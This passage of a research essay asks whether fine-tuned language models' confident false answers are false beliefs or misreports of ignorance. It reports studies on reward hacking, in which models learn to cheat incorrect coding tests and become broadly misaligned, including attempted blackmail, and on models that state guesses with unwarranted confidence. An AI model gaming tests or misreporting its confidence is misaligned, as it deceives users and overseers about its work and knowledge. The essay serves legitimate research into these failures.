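A belief should also affect what a model learns next. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with a claim about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model that learns to reward hack in training can become broadly misaligned and, for example, attempt blackmail in an unrelated test. Earlier work found that telling the model in a prompt during training that such exploits are acceptable can prevent this broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny asked whether implanting the same idea before that training would work as well.

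Llama 3.3 70B passed the behavioural tests of belief after it was trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. It expressed this idea when asked, applied it in related tasks, defended it in debate and judged its own reward hacks more favourably.

Next, they used reinforcement learning to train the model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it learned to cheat. They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores, most of them from simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The four runs that started from the SDF model scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five that started from the original model scored 0.25 to 0.36, so the implanted belief apparently made the model more misaligned. There are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine, so if the belief had no effect, the chance that the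 SDF runs would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126 (*p* = 0.008).

The prompt, by contrast, kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to cheat. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, prompting seemed to produce shallow belief and SDF deep belief, but here only the prompt changed what the model learned from its training.

SDF may have changed what the model said about reward hacking without changing the associations that guide its learning. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may even have strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment. The SDF model was already somewhat misaligned on one test before reinforcement learning began. None of the belief tests examined the model's internal states, so a truth probe might have revealed a problem that the behavioural tests missed.

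But the idea that reward hacking is acceptable is a value judgement as much as a fact, and the model had to override an existing association to adopt it. Jose and Stastny also tried documents that created a new association, between reward hacking and particular ethical positions. Models trained on these documents adopted those positions when they later learned to cheat, so SDF can influence later learning when it has no existing association to override. Most new facts don't conflict with anything the model already believes. For example, a model that learns who founded the Pellworth Observatory has no earlier belief about the founder.

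## Are confident false answers after such training false beliefs or misreports?

A fine-tuned model can give three kinds of confident false answer. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on question-and-answer pairs about observatories, and one pair wrongly names Otto Ruhl as the founder of the Pellworth Observatory.

- A taught falsehood is an answer the model learned in training. Asked who founded the Pellworth Observatory, the model says "Otto Ruhl".
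- An invented answer concerns something the model never learned. Asked about the Marrick Observatory, which appears nowhere in its training data, the model says "Clara Voss".
- A lost answer replaces one the model used to get right. Before SFT it correctly named the founder of a real company, and now it names someone else.

A confident false answer may express a false belief, misreport what the model internally represents, or do neither, and the wording alone can't show which because all three are stated without any hint of doubt. It expresses a false belief if the model believes the claim. It is a misreport if the model internally represents the truth or its own ignorance, whether or not it has anything like an intention to deceive. It may be neither if training has only linked a question to some words.

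### Schulman's argument

The best-known argument that SFT teaches models to misreport their ignorance comes from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the talk. The argument has five steps:

1. Pretraining leaves the network with something like a knowledge graph, a web of linked facts.
2. For simple questions at least, the model seems able to estimate whether it knows the answer.
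3. SFT teaches the model a way of turning the graph into answers. If the question is the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "Sci-Fi", the model learns to state what it knows.
4. If the question is the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph doesn't contain *Solo*, the model learns to answer without knowing.
5. A correct training answer can therefore teach the model to make things up.

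The move from step 4 to step 5 needs more support, because the model could also lower its loss by memorising the title without learning anything general. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, says that merely memorising the pair does no harm, but that developers want the model to learn how to answer other questions too. If it generalises from pairs like this one, he argues, it learns to make things up. He concludes that developers need reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and so penalises bad guesses.

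Learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones, so memorising isn't as harmless as Goldberg assumes. A commenter on Goldberg's post also objects that the argument makes sense if training changes only the last few layers and leaves the knowledge graph alone, but that full fine-tuning and LoRA can change the graph too.

In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, Gao reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a knowledge graph. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate demonstrations, and SFT is an example. If the demonstrator has information *h* that the model lacks, the model's best imitation of what the demonstrator writes, *x*, is

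$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

This is the same as guessing *h* and then writing as if the guess were known to be right. Suppose the model gives Clara Voss a 50% chance of being the Marrick founder and two other people 30% and 20%. A demonstrator who knows the founder always states the name without hedging. The model best imitates the demonstrator by naming Voss half the time and the others 30% and 20% of the time, all in the same assured tone. Hedging would raise the loss. The model's uncertainty remains in the probabilities of the names, but a user can't see it from one answer.

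Gao says that GPT-2 and GPT-3 already behaved this way. If so, SFT on unknown answers strengthens a habit that began in pretraining.

### If training supplies the missing fact

Schulman treats the model's knowledge as fixed while it learns to answer, but SFT can add facts. Suppose the training pair correctly names Hanna Dressel as the Pellworth founder, and the model eventually recalls the fact in new wordings, uses it and keeps to it under challenge. Its answer is then sincere. But SFT updates are largest while the right answer still has a low probability, so most of the training toward asserting her name happened before the model knew the fact. Those early updates could have taught the model more generally to give a name even when it has no stored knowledge to support it, and the smaller later updates would do little to undo that.

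There is evidence that training a model to assert answers it doesn't have is not enough to make it lose answers it does have. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a model that could change only its attention layers fitted just 1.0% of the unknown facts, so training pushed it throughout to assert answers it didn't have. It still kept nearly all its accuracy on well-known facts. Gekhman and colleagues also found that the damage came mainly after their model had fitted the unknown facts.

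Neither result shows whether the early updates encourage invented answers, because a model that has never learned to decline will answer every question anyway. Testing this requires models that can say "I don't know". The closest evidence comes from three models that Becker and colleagues trained with equal numbers of refusals. Only the model whose other training answers were limited to known claims often declined to answer after training, as Schulman's argument implies.

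It remains unclear whether a model would keep guessing once it had properly learned the claims. Researchers could test this by teaching one model the new facts from varied documents before running SFT on questions about them, and giving another model only the SFT. Both models would also train on some refusals. If training a model to assert facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess, the model that learned the facts first should decline more questions about observatories it has never heard of.

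The Dressel fact may instead remain an isolated mapping. In that case, the model probably has no belief about the founder to misreport. It could still misreport its ignorance if it states the name while some internal state marks the observatory as unfamiliar. Failure to recall a fact also doesn't prove that the model has no belief about it, because the model may recognise an answer that it can't produce.

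Even if fine-tuning gives a model new facts, that doesn't settle whether its confident false answers are false beliefs or misreports. The same training can give the model a genuine belief about one fact and teach it to guess about others.

### Guesses that follow the training answers

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what a model does when it doesn't know. They start from the idea that a model can lower its loss on examples it can't answer by learning one "blind guess" that suits them all:

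$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P(y), s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the training target for example *i* and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The guess does not depend on the question. In SFT it is the mixture of answers in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that, after training, the model would default to this guess for unfamiliar questions.

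They ran SFT on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the options A to D. In another, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, equally often. On those unfamiliar questions, a model that gives B and C a probability of 50% each has an average loss of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for giving all four options 25% each.

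On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right answer. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each option, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

The same thing happened with short written answers. For questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, Kang and colleagues measured familiarity by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. They then compared three versions of the training data:

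| Training targets | Answers to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The right answer for every question | Increasingly wrong |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the right answer for the rest | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| As many "I don't know" targets, but not matched to familiarity | "I don't know" about as often as for familiar questions |

The last two models were trained on the same number of refusals, so the difference came from which questions were paired with refusals. This is good evidence that unfamiliar training examples influence invented answers, and that a model can distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones well enough to respond to them differently.

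It is weaker evidence of misreporting, because the model could behave this way without representing its own ignorance. Perhaps it learns a default answer, which a stored fact overrides when the question is familiar. An unfamiliar question activates no stored fact, so the model gives the default. On that account, "Clara Voss" is the default answer, and no internal state contradicts it.

Kang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed when declining also scored −3, and declined when declining scored 0. Random guessing among four options scores −1.75 on average, so in each case the model followed the best policy for a model that knew nothing about the question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on theoretical work with researchers at OpenAI, Vempala blames post-training for the same kind of incentive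 to guess. If "I don't know" scores the same as an error, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making.

### Whether signs of ignorance survive

The case for calling invented answers misreports depends on whether the model still has some internal sign that it doesn't know. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue that it does. They ran SFT on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, after which the model said it didn't know much less often. They then trained linear classifiers on its internal states to separate the answerable questions in FalseQA from the unanswerable ones, which rest on false premises.

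The classifiers worked well at every layer. Those trained on the model before SFT also worked on the fine-tuned model without retraining, so the internal difference between the two kinds of question had barely changed. Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT damages a model's ability to express what it knows about its own limits but leaves that knowledge intact.

They also found that honesty recovered after only 60 further training steps on examples that teach refusal. They take this as a sign that the model still had the ability, but the detailed results are less clear. Their F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

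| Model after SFT on HotpotQA | False premises: F1 | False premises: refusal gap | Non-existent concepts: F1 | Non-existent concepts: refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 56.5% | 23.3 points | 35.5% | 13.8 points |
| Refusal training | 68.6% | 20.9 points | 68.3% | 8.9 points |
| Selected neurons restored | 68.3% | 17.6 points | 71.9% | 35.8 points |

Refusal training raised both F1 scores but narrowed both gaps. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses everything gets an F1 of about 67%, so much of the apparent recovery could be indiscriminate refusal. Shi and colleagues propose resetting the neurons most important for honesty to their values before SFT, with small corrections. This widened the gap on four of the five test sets, including the one on non-existent concepts. But resetting weights may bring back an ability that SFT had removed, so the classifiers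 are better evidence that the ability survived SFT.

Even the classifiers may not be detecting ignorance. A question with a false premise may contain odd combinations of words, and a classifier could be detecting those instead. The researchers also didn't specifically choose training answers that the model didn't know, so the experiment covers ordinary SFT, not SFT on unknown facts in particular.

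*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) is less optimistic about such signals, arguing that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If that is right, an invented answer should be detectable because the model has nothing to recall, but a taught falsehood would look like knowledge because the model recalls "Otto Ruhl" as it would a true answer.

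When Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite model refused to write a biography, the ordinary SFT model had almost always made things up about that person. The Recall Rewrite model must therefore have had some usable sign of its ignorance, although in tests on other subjects it also refused to describe a few well-known ones. Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" model likewise kept its accuracy through 50 epochs on the questions it answered. But both models were trained on refusals, which could have preserved the signal or taught the models to use it.

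The signal can weaken. Sutradhar and Roger's models became much more likely to accept invented entities as real after training on documents about a single false claim. If a model comes to treat the Marrick Observatory as familiar, its confident false answers about the observatory are less likely to be misreports of ignorance.

A more direct test would be to ask a model how likely its answers are to be right, before SFT and again after it has fitted unknown facts. Some questions would have to be about subjects that appear in neither pretraining nor SFT. If the model's stated confidence rose on those questions while a classifier could still detect unfamiliarity as well as before, SFT would have changed the model's report but not its underlying state.

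### Answers a model can recognise but not give

There is no sharp line between knowing and not knowing a fact, as *The Future of Facts* found by testing recall and recognition separately. The researchers fully fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, each presented as ten paraphrased statements rather than question-and-answer pairs. In the recognition test, a model had to accept the right answer and reject a plausible wrong one, so a model that accepted everything would score 50%.

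In every model family, recognition developed before recall, so for part of the training models could produce almost none of the answers but recognised them well above chance. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition fell gradually and levelled off at a higher point, especially in the larger models.

If facts from pretraining behave in the same way, many lost answers aren't false beliefs. The model would name the wrong founder but still recognise the right one. This would be a retrieval failure, and a misreport only if the model also represented its own wrong answer as false. The recognition test doesn't show whether it does, because the researchers supplied the wrong answers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, however, attributes lost answers to interference between similar entities, and reports that self-distillation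 prevents the model's representations of untrained entities from drifting. This suggests that if ordinary SFT lets them drift far enough, the model may no longer represent the right answer at all.

A model retrained to give a false answer may still accept the old answer when asked about it. If it names Otto Ruhl as the founder but also agrees that Hanna Dressel was the founder, it holds the falsehood less firmly than someone who believes it was Ruhl and rejects Dressel.

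A model may have partial knowledge of a fact even if its answers seem invented and it fails every attempt to state the fact. In tests on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash recognised some facts they couldn't produce, particularly about older or less widely reported events.

### What would count as a belief

How to classify these cases depends on what a belief is. On a dispositional view, to believe a claim is to be disposed to speak, reason and act as if it were true in a wide range of situations. On this view, an isolated mapping isn't a belief, whatever the network contains. An invented answer could become a belief if the model named Clara Voss however the question was worded and also used her name in a history of the observatory.

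On a representational view, a model believes a claim only if it has an internal state that represents the claim and guides the model as its other information does. A truth probe is evidence of such a state only if changing the state also changes what the model says and infers. A model could therefore believe that Dressel founded the observatory even if training led it to say "Ruhl".

There may also sometimes be no fact of the matter about whether a confident false answer is a false belief or a misreport. Slocum and colleagues' prompted models passed a truth probe but often gave up the claim under pressure, so the two views can disagree about the same model. Someone who thinks "belief" is only a rough description of behaviour can accept both results and deny that there is anything more to find out. This position would gain support if better tests kept giving conflicting results for the same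 claim, and lose support if changing one internal state reliably changed the model's answers, inferences and resistance to challenge together.

Researchers can still look for observations that favour one reading of a false answer over another.

| False answer | Evidence of a false belief | Evidence of a misreport | Evidence of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught falsehood | The model uses the claim in new tasks and rejects the truth | It represents the truth as true and the taught answer as false | The answer appears only after the trained question |
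| Invented answer | The model repeats the same name in new wordings and builds on it | It states a name while a tested internal signal indicates ignorance | The name changes between samples and no signal of ignorance appears |
| Lost answer | The model gives the same wrong answer in new wordings and rejects the right one | It recognises the right answer and rejects its own | It accepts both answers, or can't reliably judge either |

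Betting could help show whether invented answers are false beliefs or misreports, because it doesn't require access to the network. Under Kang and colleagues' second scoring rule, a right answer earns 2 points, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining earns 0, so answering is better on average only if the answer is more than 60% likely to be right. If a model asserts that Clara Voss founded the observatory but declines to answer once a prompt explains this rule, its assertion overstated its confidence. The prompt might also make the model more cautious in general, so the test should check that it still answers questions about facts it knows.

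The three kinds of false answer probably have different explanations. Taught falsehoods can become false beliefs when the training text is as rich as Slocum and colleagues' documents, but nobody has shown this for short question-and-answer pairs. Invented answers are the most likely to be misreports of ignorance, since models often keep some signal that separates what they know from what they don't. Lost answers look more like memory failures than false beliefs or misreports, at least where the model can still recognise the truth.
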